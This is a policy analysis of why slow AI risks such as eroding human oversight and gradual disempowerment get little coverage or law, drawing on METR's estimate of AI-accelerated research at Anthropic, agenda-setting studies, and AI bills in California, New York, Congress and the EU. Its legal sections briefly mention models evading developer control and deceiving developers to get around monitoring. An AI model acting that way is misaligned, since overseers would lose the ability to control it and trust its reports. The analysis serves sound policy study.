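AI systems at Anthropic were gradually doing more of the work of developing new AI systems, and this made news in November 2026 when outside researchers quantified it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in September that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, which would erode oversight.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

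The Associated Press reported the estimate the day METR released it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, opened with the doubled pace and connected it to Amodei's appeal for the industry to slow down. They also noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Later in the article, they explained that METR might be overstating the acceleration, because AI may improve faster at tasks a computer can grade than at messier work.

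"Twice as fast" is easy to put in a headline, but the evidence behind it is more complicated. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

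The episode shows that a slow trend can make the news on the day someone publishes a figure for it. It is weaker evidence that the figure caused the coverage, because other figures had already been published. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described a considerable speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of its pace of research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites later Anthropic documents that gave speedup factors of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found METR's estimate surprising.

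If METR's figure got more coverage than these, it could be because it was higher, came from outside the company, or was published shortly before the share sale. Counting the articles after each publication would show how large the difference was, but telling these reasons apart would take many more cases.

Reporters were also covering the trend before METR published anything. On September 18, after disclosures that week from two leading AI companies, Barrett (2026) reported for Scripps News in *AI is now building its own successor* that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself. This coverage looks more like a result of organizations supplying stories. It also appeared ten days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when editors already wanted stories about AI.

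METR's estimate is not yet an indicator like the unemployment rate, which a government agency publishes every month whether or not employers like the result. METR needed Anthropic's invitation to see the data and could not publish much of what it saw. If it repeated the exercise every quarter with the same method, reporters could compare results and expect a new one every three months.

The case may also overstate how much attention slow risks get in general, because this trend is not very slow. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Readers who worry about that are thinking of something close to a sudden takeover. A doubling over a year is also much easier to notice than a change of a few percent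 a year, so the coverage is weak evidence of how much attention a 30-year process would get.

### The threshold Anthropic announced

A threshold can give a slow process a date by dividing it into a before and an after, much as the lake graph did. Anthropic's policy on when increasingly capable models require more precautions includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. As Cotra describes it, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power.

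In early November 2026, the documents for Anthropic's share sale said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended version on November 10 said it had met it. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Reporters now had an event to report, even though the models were much the same as the day before.

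The announcement marks when a company reached a judgment, but the process may have crossed the line earlier. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months before the announcement, were already past the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

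Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable when people measure a gradual process imperfectly. If the pace of research rises by 0.1 of its old level every month and the measurement could be off by up to 0.3, the estimated crossing date could be wrong by up to three months in either direction. Including expected progress in the definition adds more uncertainty, because two people with the same measurements can disagree about what comes next.

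Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to the pace of its research to settle the question in November. Companies tell investors about important risks before they sell shares and revise the documents as the sale approaches. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later. Without the sale, the same judgment might have appeared months later in a technical report that few journalists read.

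The case shows that an institution can give a gradual process a date if it chooses a threshold in advance. We can't tell from it how much coverage the date produced, because METR's estimate, the share sale and Amodei's appeal were all in the news within the same few weeks. A better test would compare coverage of similar AI trends at companies with and without a public threshold.

A company crosses a threshold only once, and the trend can then continue for years without giving reporters another event to cover. Monthly figures don't have this drawback, and neither did the lake in the experiment, which either froze or didn't freeze every winter. A company that defines its own threshold, interprets the evidence and writes the announcement also has a good deal of control over when the news comes out.

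### A feature about gradual disempowerment

METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold each turned part of a slow process into a dated event. In October 2026, CBS News covered gradual disempowerment without such an event. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduces the idea through the constant arrival of new AI assistants from large technology companies. The full headline adds that the scenario "may be the hardest to stop", and the summary line says that researchers think the time to prepare is now, quoting one who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

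Gradual disempowerment has almost none of the features that usually get a slow problem into the news. It has no agreed measure, and nobody can photograph it or point to the person who caused it. The article about it shows that slowness does not make coverage impossible and that none of these features is essential.

Shaun Raviv, who wrote the article, is a fellow funded through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI, so his pay did not depend entirely on the newsroom's budget. This fits the explanation that slow risks need an organization behind them, though the Tarbell Center supplied a reporter, whereas a campaign group would supply a press release. An editor short of money has good reason to put off a feature on an unfamiliar idea, because it can take many interviews and no rival is likely to publish it first. A fellowship makes waiting less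 necessary by helping to pay the reporter.

Theobscurity of the subject may also have helped. The headline described a scenario "you've never heard of", which made the lack of earlier coverage a reason to read. That probably works once or twice, but it wouldn't give an editor a reason to run a tenth article about disempowerment.

One article isn't enough to show that the fellowship led to the coverage. CBS News might have assigned the story to a staff reporter anyway, especially after the wave of extinction stories in September. Late that month, the network asked in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* whether people should take recent declarations of AI's threat to humanity seriously. That piece responded to current news, and by October its audience knew what an "AI doom scenario" was. CBS may have run the feature on gradual disempowerment because a more sudden danger had already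 made readers curious.

To separate the two explanations, someone could compare newsrooms that host such fellows with similar newsrooms that applied but did not get one. If funding matters, the hosts should publish more articles on slow risks that have no recent event behind them, and the difference should appear when a fellow arrives and shrink when the fellowship ends. If the September surge was the cause, both groups should have published more of these articles that autumn.

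## Does coverage change what the public and governments act on?

A funded reporter or a monthly figure can put a slow risk in the news, but that affects regulation only if coverage changes what people worry about or what officials do. Randomized experiments show that coverage can affect the public. The evidence on officials comes mostly from case histories and long-run trends, which makes cause harder to establish.

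### From the news to the public

In the fall of 1968, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet chosen a presidential candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three things the government should act on. They also measured how much attention the newspapers, magazines and television newscasts that reached the town gave to the main issues. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they reported a correlation of 0.97 between the emphasis in major news stories and the voters' priorities, where 1 would be a perfect match.

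The comparison covered only five main issues. Five issues can be ranked in 120 orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the study could not show that the news had influenced voters. Editors might have been covering what readers already cared about, or the candidates' speeches and the war in Vietnam might have shaped the priorities of both groups.

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, got around this problem by altering the news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch a newscast on four consecutive days. Each newscast appeared to be a recording of the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had cut some stories and inserted older ones about a particular national problem. They randomly assigned viewing groups to the different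 versions and asked everyone to rate eight problems before the first broadcast and again a day after the last.

| Date | Subject of the added stories | Viewers | Total length | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Weak US defenses | 13 | 18 minutes | 6th | 2nd |
| February 1981 | Weak US defenses | 15 | 17 minutes | 6th | 4th |
| February 1981 | Pollution | 14 | 15 minutes | 5th | 2nd |
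| February 1981 | Inflation | 15 | 21 minutes | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The pollution result matters most for slow risks because fifteen minutes of television moved a slow problem up three places, at least as far as a similar amount moved defense in the same experiment. Iyengar and colleagues think coverage of inflation didn't raise its importance to viewers because they had already rated it 18.5 out of 20. The inflation result also fits the idea that news has less influence on problems people experience directly.

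These experiments were small, with 72 people in all, including the control group. The participants had agreed not to watch network news at home, so the added stories had less competition than usual. Because the second questionnaire came a day after the last broadcast, the results don't show whether anyone was still worried about pollution a month later.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports a much larger study outside the laboratory. The researchers persuaded 48 news outlets to let them influence when certain articles ran. In each of 35 experiments, a few outlets agreed to write about the same policy area, and the researchers randomly chose which of two weeks the articles would appear in. They then compared the number of Twitter posts about that policy area in the two weeks. The articles produced extra posts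 equal to about 63% of a normal day's total, or a rise of about 9% over the whole week.

Most of these outlets were small or medium-sized. The experiment set the timing of the articles at random, so an event can't explain the increase. This is good evidence that articles can get people talking about a subject even when nothing has just happened. But people can post about a subject without caring much about it, and those who post about policy are probably more interested in politics than most voters are.

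*A Meta-Analysis of News Media's Public Agenda-Setting Effects, 1972–2015* (Luo, Burley, Moe and Sui, 2019) combined 67 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.49, weaker than the Chapel Hill result. If coverage caused all of that correlation, it would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in how important people consider different issues. Many of these studies share the Chapel Hill study's weakness, so the true effect could be smaller.

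Newer experiments also give reason for caution. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with a major news organization on four experiments, on subjects including crime and the economy. The title describes the influence of such outlets as limited. But they studied what people know and believe, and news could have little effect on beliefs while still affecting which subjects people think about.

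News coverage appears to have a moderately strong effect on which issues the public considers important. More coverage of the erosion of oversight would probably make more people call it important, at least for a while.

### Why attention fades

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely concentrate on a domestic problem for long, even when it remains unsolved. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

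1. A problem exists, and often is at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public. People are confident that somebody can fix the problem soon.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. A newer problem attracts their attention.
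5. Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs that governments set up in the second and third stages usually survive.

A risk that never produces an event could stay in the first stage for decades. Downs allows that the public might become alarmed "for other reasons", but says little about what those reasons could be.

Downs also names three traits of problems that go through the cycle. Most people don't suffer from the problem, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting or no longer is. Gradual disempowerment would have the last two. It might lack the first, since nearly everyone would lose influence, and he thought direct suffering kept people's attention on a problem. But people could lose influence without feeling it, especially if they were getting richer, and then the loss would do little to hold their attention.

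The levees of New Orleans show how much harm can follow when attention fades. After Hurricane Betsy hit the city in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on flood protection and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the completion date to 1991 and then to 2008 (Healy and Malhotra, 2009, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*), so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

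Downs based his cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested it by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade of activity, during or just after the peak in public concern. In areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterward. Some of that increase could reflect the general growth of government, but it fits Downs's claim that institutions created during a surge of attention outlast it.

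Peters and Hogwood found no organizational changes in the environmental area before the 1960s, then 11 in the 1960s and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982. This is also encouraging for people worried about slow risks, because much environmental damage builds up slowly and government still responded. If a burst of concern creates an agency with its own staff and budget, the agency can keep measuring a slow problem after voters lose interest.

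### Indicators and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how officials come to take a problem seriously in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on more than 200 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He concluded that three streams flow through government largely independently. The first is problems, the second is proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years, and the third is politics, including elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups. A major change becomes likely when all three come together during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. Someone then has to use the window by attaching a proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve.

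Kingdon distinguished between a condition, which people put up with, and a problem, which they think somebody should do something about. Both events and indicators can turn a condition into a problem. Officials in his study followed figures such as highway deaths and the cost of health programs, and paid particular attention to changes. Some policy windows also open on a schedule, because a program needs a new budget or a law is about to expire.

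On this account, a risk that never produces an event can still reach the policy agenda if someone measures it regularly. News coverage may not be essential. Kingdon's interviewees described the media as important in only about a quarter of his interviews, far less often than they did interest groups or researchers. He had expected the media to matter more, and he suggested that reporters tend to move between stories too quickly to have a lasting effect on the agenda. A table in an annual report that a congressional committee has to read could do more than a front-page article to put a slow risk on the agenda.

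Gradual disempowerment is badly placed in two of the three streams because it has neither an established indicator nor a concrete plan for preventing it. Coverage alone would not supply the plan. *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the lack of a workable plan with American immigration policy, which gets enormous attention but stays much the same because reform proposals are unlikely to win support from both parties.

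Erosion of oversight seems easier for governments to act on. An agency could publish the share of automated decisions that a person had read, and legislators could set a minimum. They might do this when they renew the agency's budget, without waiting for anything to go wrong.

### What disasters do to the agenda

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The last condition gives groups outside government an opening, because officials and industry have no head start in deciding what the event means.

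Birkland found that Congress responded quite differently to different kinds of disaster, and he attributes much of the difference to who was organized beforehand.

| Disaster | Organized groups | Typical response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Scientists and engineers who wanted stronger buildings and more research | Discussion of how to reduce future damage |
| Hurricanes | Few groups pressing for prevention | Discussion mostly of relief |
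| Oil spills | Environmental groups, opposed by the oil and shipping industries | Pressure for stricter law after a large, visible spill |
| Nuclear accidents | Strong groups for and against nuclear power | Argument about what the accident had shown |

The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 is the clearest example of coverage leading to government action. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, then passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the tanker ran aground in Alaska. Photographs of oil-covered birds made the harm hard to dispute. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was harder to interpret because it caused little visible damage. Opponents of nuclear power saw a narrow escape, while supporters saw safety systems that had worked.

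A risk without an event gets none of this help, but people worried about it can sometimes point to an event elsewhere. In January 2005, experts were already warning that aging levees in California's Central Valley were a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action followed only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, about 2,000 miles away. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, though many lived far from the valley. Healy and Malhotra, who describe the case, note that supporters cited Katrina in the official ballot argument.

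Using an incident to draw attention to a slow risk works best when the incident closely resembles the feared harm. A flood in Louisiana is clearly relevant to a levee in California, but the false tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police is less clearly relevant to whether officials still read a benefits system's decisions. Legislators who reacted to the tip might restrict tests on live websites, which could be sensible but would not change anything at the benefits office. An incident may therefore draw attention to a slow risk without leading to the policy needed to address it.

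The difference between earthquakes and hurricanes is more encouraging, because seismologists and engineers had proposals ready before earthquakes happened. Researchers who study AI oversight could also prepare proposals before an incident, although they can't choose which incident it will be.

### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal in a short time, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Legislators can deal with only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of officials, companies and experts who mostly agree about what the problem is. These groups ignore or play down signs of trouble, partly because their shared view of the subject makes those signs seem unimportant. Once the subject attracts wider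 attention, newcomers describe it in a new way and take it to courts, committees or state governments that the original groups don't control.

The eventual policy change can be large because the problem grows while the government waits. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year, and the government acts only when it sees a gap of ten units between the problem and its policy. It does nothing for ten years, then has to make up ten years' growth at once. If poor measurement means officials see only half the real gap, they wait 20 years and have to make up twice as much.

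Nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. In the 1950s, a close circle of officials and companies controlled nuclear policy and presented nuclear energy as clean and modern. Critics later raised safety and environmental objections in the courts and other parts of government, and press coverage turned against the industry. Much of this change came before the accident at Three Mile Island, which might seem to explain it. Orders for new American plants had nearly stopped by then.

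This account is the most hopeful of the four for a risk that never produces an event. Policy can change because people start to see a familiar subject differently. For example, they might come to see AI in public offices as a question of who is in charge rather than a way to save money. But the account can't predict when the change will come, or whether it will be in time. It also assumes that voters, courts and legislators keep the power to act once they pay attention. If gradual disempowerment weakens that power, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a late correction might fail.

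In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020), the crisis researchers Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard call this kind of threat a creeping crisis. They define it as a threat to important values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities never deal with it adequately.

Antibiotic-resistant bacteria are a good example. They spread gradually through hospitals and farms in many countries, and a patient who dies of a resistant infection usually appears in the news, if at all, as one person who died of an infection. Yet health agencies publish figures on the threat, and the United Nations General Assembly held a high-level meeting about it in 2016. Those figures put resistance on the agenda, but they didn't make new antibiotics profitable or lead every country to use the old ones sparingly.

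This case weakens the assumption that slow risks are neglected mainly because they get too little publicity. Officials may know about a creeping crisis but never face a moment when doing nothing is more embarrassing than acting. Boin and colleagues' approach makes foreshadowing events easy to identify once a crisis has arrived, but officials see many small incidents that lead to nothing, and they can't treat all of them as the start of something large.

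### Do voters reward prevention?

Elected officials have less reason to deal with a slow risk if voters don't reward them for doing so. Healy and Malhotra tested this with natural disasters, using presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 American counties and county equivalents. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief or on preparedness.

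Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. It may have had a small positive one, but even the top of the 95% range is only about a seventh of the estimated effect of relief.

Preparedness was nevertheless an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it reduced damage by $7.37 in one four-year election cycle. They then added up the benefits over all later cycles, assuming 4% annual interest and that the protection loses 6% of its value a year:

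total value = $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The two numbers in the brackets are the interest and the loss of value over four years. If the published standard error is right, the 95% range for the total is roughly $3 to $27. An additional dollar would probably do less good than the average one, because governments tend to build the most urgent projects first. Even $3 would be a good return, yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

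When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. Perhaps voters reward politicians who send them money, rather than caring only about harm that has already happened. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending came as payments, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness in that form. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had heard about the preparedness projects.

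Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think that is the more likely explanation. In two national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even when it required trade-offs, and preferred it to relief. Many people brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. They cite another study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

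Survey respondents can support prevention without having to pay for it, and campaigners are more likely to put a measure on the ballot if they expect it to pass. Still, the two findings are compatible. Voters may like prevention but fail to reward it because they hear about relief, which gets news coverage after a disaster, and rarely hear about drainage projects. If so, more coverage of preventive work could change what politicians gain from it. That would strengthen the case for covering slow risks, since coverage would matter even where the public already supports prevention.

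Both studies concern the prevention of sudden disasters, where success may be easier to show. When a levee holds during a flood, a mayor can point to the dry streets. An official who protects human oversight in a benefits office will never have a comparable event to point to. Even 20 years later, critics could say that oversight would have survived anyway and that the agency wasted money on people to read decisions.

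### When less attention helps

Governments do a lot of useful work that few voters notice, although people who want them to act on slow risks usually want more publicity. The United States often sent drought relief despite little television coverage. Engineers revise building codes and statistical agencies add questions to surveys without much public debate. A standard for recording how often people overrule an AI system could also advance through a technical committee, if nobody powerful objected.

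Publicity also has drawbacks, because a prominent subject gives political parties a reason to take opposite sides. Experts who could once have agreed on a technical measure may then find that supporting it signals loyalty to one party. Climate change is the usual example, and Gilens and colleagues describe it as one of the most politically polarized issues of the period. Something similar might be starting with AI, since the trends among liberals and conservatives diverge in YouGov's surveys about extinction. A long-lasting monitoring program would be harder to build if each new administration wanted to cancel it.

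Intense attention can also produce bad law. Britain's Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act quickly in 1991, after newspapers reported a series of attacks. The law banned certain types of dog, although critics argue that an owner's behavior matters more than the breed. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the American government may have focused too much on airline security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it was visible to voters. Laws on slow risks might be less prone to this mistake, since legislators face no public deadline.

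Organized interests meet less resistance when few voters are watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Most voters paid no attention to these rules, which were technical and seemed remote from daily life. Politicians had little to gain from mastering them and deferred to managers, who knew the subject and cared a lot about the outcome. The managers mostly got the rules they wanted. Culpepper argues that business loses much of this advantage when an issue becomes important to voters, because politicians then have a reason to oppose what business wants.

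Takeover rules differ greatly from AI oversight, but the conditions he describes are similar. The subject is technical, and the companies have the expertise and much of the data. METR could assess the pace of Anthropic's research only because the company invited it to. If voters aren't interested in such assessments, a legislator who wants to make them compulsory has to rely on the companies to learn what is practical, and gets little credit for overruling them.

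Whether low attention helps therefore depends partly on who would pay for the policy. Companies that sell automated decision systems to benefits offices might accept a record-keeping rule because it costs them little. A rule requiring an official to read every refusal would remove much of the saving that makes their product attractive, so they would have good reason to lobby against it. The claimants who would benefit are scattered, and most of them don't know whether a person read their case.

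## Which AI risks get laws and research money?

A law can neglect slow harms by defining the harm it addresses as an event, which excludes slow harms of any size, or by covering slow harms but requiring people to act only after an incident. American laws on the most capable AI models mostly define harm as an event. European law covers some slow harms and imposes continuous duties to prevent them, but its reporting rules still depend on incidents. Research money is harder to classify because funders rarely record how quickly the harm they hope to prevent would develop.

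### Deaths or damage from a single incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates companies that develop frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

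- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude most slow harm. A risk that a model will help kill 51 people at once counts, but a risk that it will help kill 50 people on each of 20 occasions doesn't, even though 1,000 people would die. The law doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer might persuade a court to treat a long series of connected events as one, though that would be harder for a trend with no clear beginning.

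Automated decisions can do more than $1 billion of harm without any large incident. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt program used an automated calculation to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits, with far less checking by officials than before. In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion (more than US$1 billion), spread over about 433,000 people, or only about A$4,070 each. SB 53 would not have covered Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic rather than a frontier model, but the same harm from a frontier model would not meet the law's definition either.

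Under SB 53, a lack of human oversight matters only as a circumstance of a cyberattack or crime, not as a harm in its own right. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the law as focused on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy. The news organization CalMatters (2025) points out that the law also leaves out the systems governments use to score people in ways that can deprive them of public services.

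Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This fourth kind comes closest to covering erosion of oversight, but it doesn't cover people who stop checking what a model does.

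Other duties in SB 53 don't depend on an incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models that circumvent oversight, and review it every year. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of risks from their internal use of frontier models. A developer could therefore report, before anyone was hurt, that its control over its models was gradually weakening, provided it thought this could lead to a catastrophe as the law defines it.

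The public would probably not see such a report, because these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents. If that yearly report became public, it could work as an indicator, but only of incidents, so it could show zero every year while oversight weakened.

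State officials must also review three of the law's definitions each year and recommend updates, starting in January 2027. These definitions determine which models and companies the law covers. The definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes slow harm, has no scheduled review.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended version from the New York State Senate uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. In both states, the report must include the date of the incident, which a slow harm does not have.

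New York's law makes slightly more allowance for slow risks. From 2028, the state office that runs it must publish its incident figures in a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders. The office may add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include a trend. The largest developers also pay the office's running costs, so it could keep working after public interest faded. Peters and Hogwood found that agencies created during a surge of attention often do.

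### Imminent danger in two federal proposals

The main bill on catastrophic AI risk before Congress in the autumn of 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It too ties catastrophic risk to a single incident, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. But companies would have to report some incidents earlier than in California. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, without requiring that anyone be hurt.

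This is an improvement for people worried about oversight, since a series of harmless escapes would leave a record. But the events would still have to be discrete. If a company's engineers understood a little less each month about what their models were doing, there would be nothing to report.

The bill also addresses the slow risk that auditors grow close to the companies they check, which can happen without any single corrupt decision. It would license outside organizations to check developers' safety work and have Congress's audit agency report every year on whether those organizations remained independent of the developers. The bill's drafters evidently knew how to write a regular check on a gradual decline, but they applied it to the auditors rather than to human control of AI.

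In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

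The department could not then block the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

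Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He said the company took the risk threshold from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. The blogger and AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the courts' usual weighing of harms and benefits suits ordinary industrial dangers, but not irreversible mistakes such as a permanent loss of control.

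The word "imminent" suits slow risks poorly because a gradual process may not become imminently dangerous until late, when, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people may have lost much of their power to reverse it. Even without that word, blocking a model would be a poor remedy for gradual disempowerment, because no single model causes it. If a court removed one, companies and governments would probably hand the same decisions to another. Critics of the draft therefore have a stronger case on takeovers and cyberattacks than they would on slow loss of influence, which needs rules for the people who use AI.

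Anthropic had published a wider set of proposals in June that named four catastrophic risks, the fourth being AI speeding up the development of AI (Quartz, 2026). This process is gradual, though possibly fast. Hashim says the draft bill has some useful provisions on it, but Politico does not list it among the three grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic addressed job displacement in a separate economic framework, which proposed measures such as wage insurance and a larger safety net. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* calls that framework less detailed and notes that it left funding and implementation for later.

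### European duties that apply before anything goes wrong

The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used to decide who gets public benefits, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers any "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

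This is much broader than the California definition because nobody has to die and no minimum sum applies. One wrongful refusal could qualify if it breached a fundamental-rights obligation. The definition also covers harm caused "indirectly". If a doctor relies on an AI system's misreading of a scan, the resulting injury counts even though the doctor made the decision, according to a guide by Standard Intelligence, a compliance company. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a similar duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by act legal, a law firm network.

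| Law or bill | What someone must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident, usually involving injury or damage | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of a listed kind | 72 hours after an evaluator's assessment |
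| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, including a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure |

Other parts of the EU AI Act provide the strongest counterexample to the idea that laws favor sudden harms. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply to everyday use and address the erosion of oversight almost directly.

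The Act's rules for general-purpose models also cover more than discrete incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 helps developers of the most capable models comply. Developers who sign it must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or important decision-makers. They must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, such as harm to democratic processes or the concentration of power. Manipulation and concentration of power could build up over years. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

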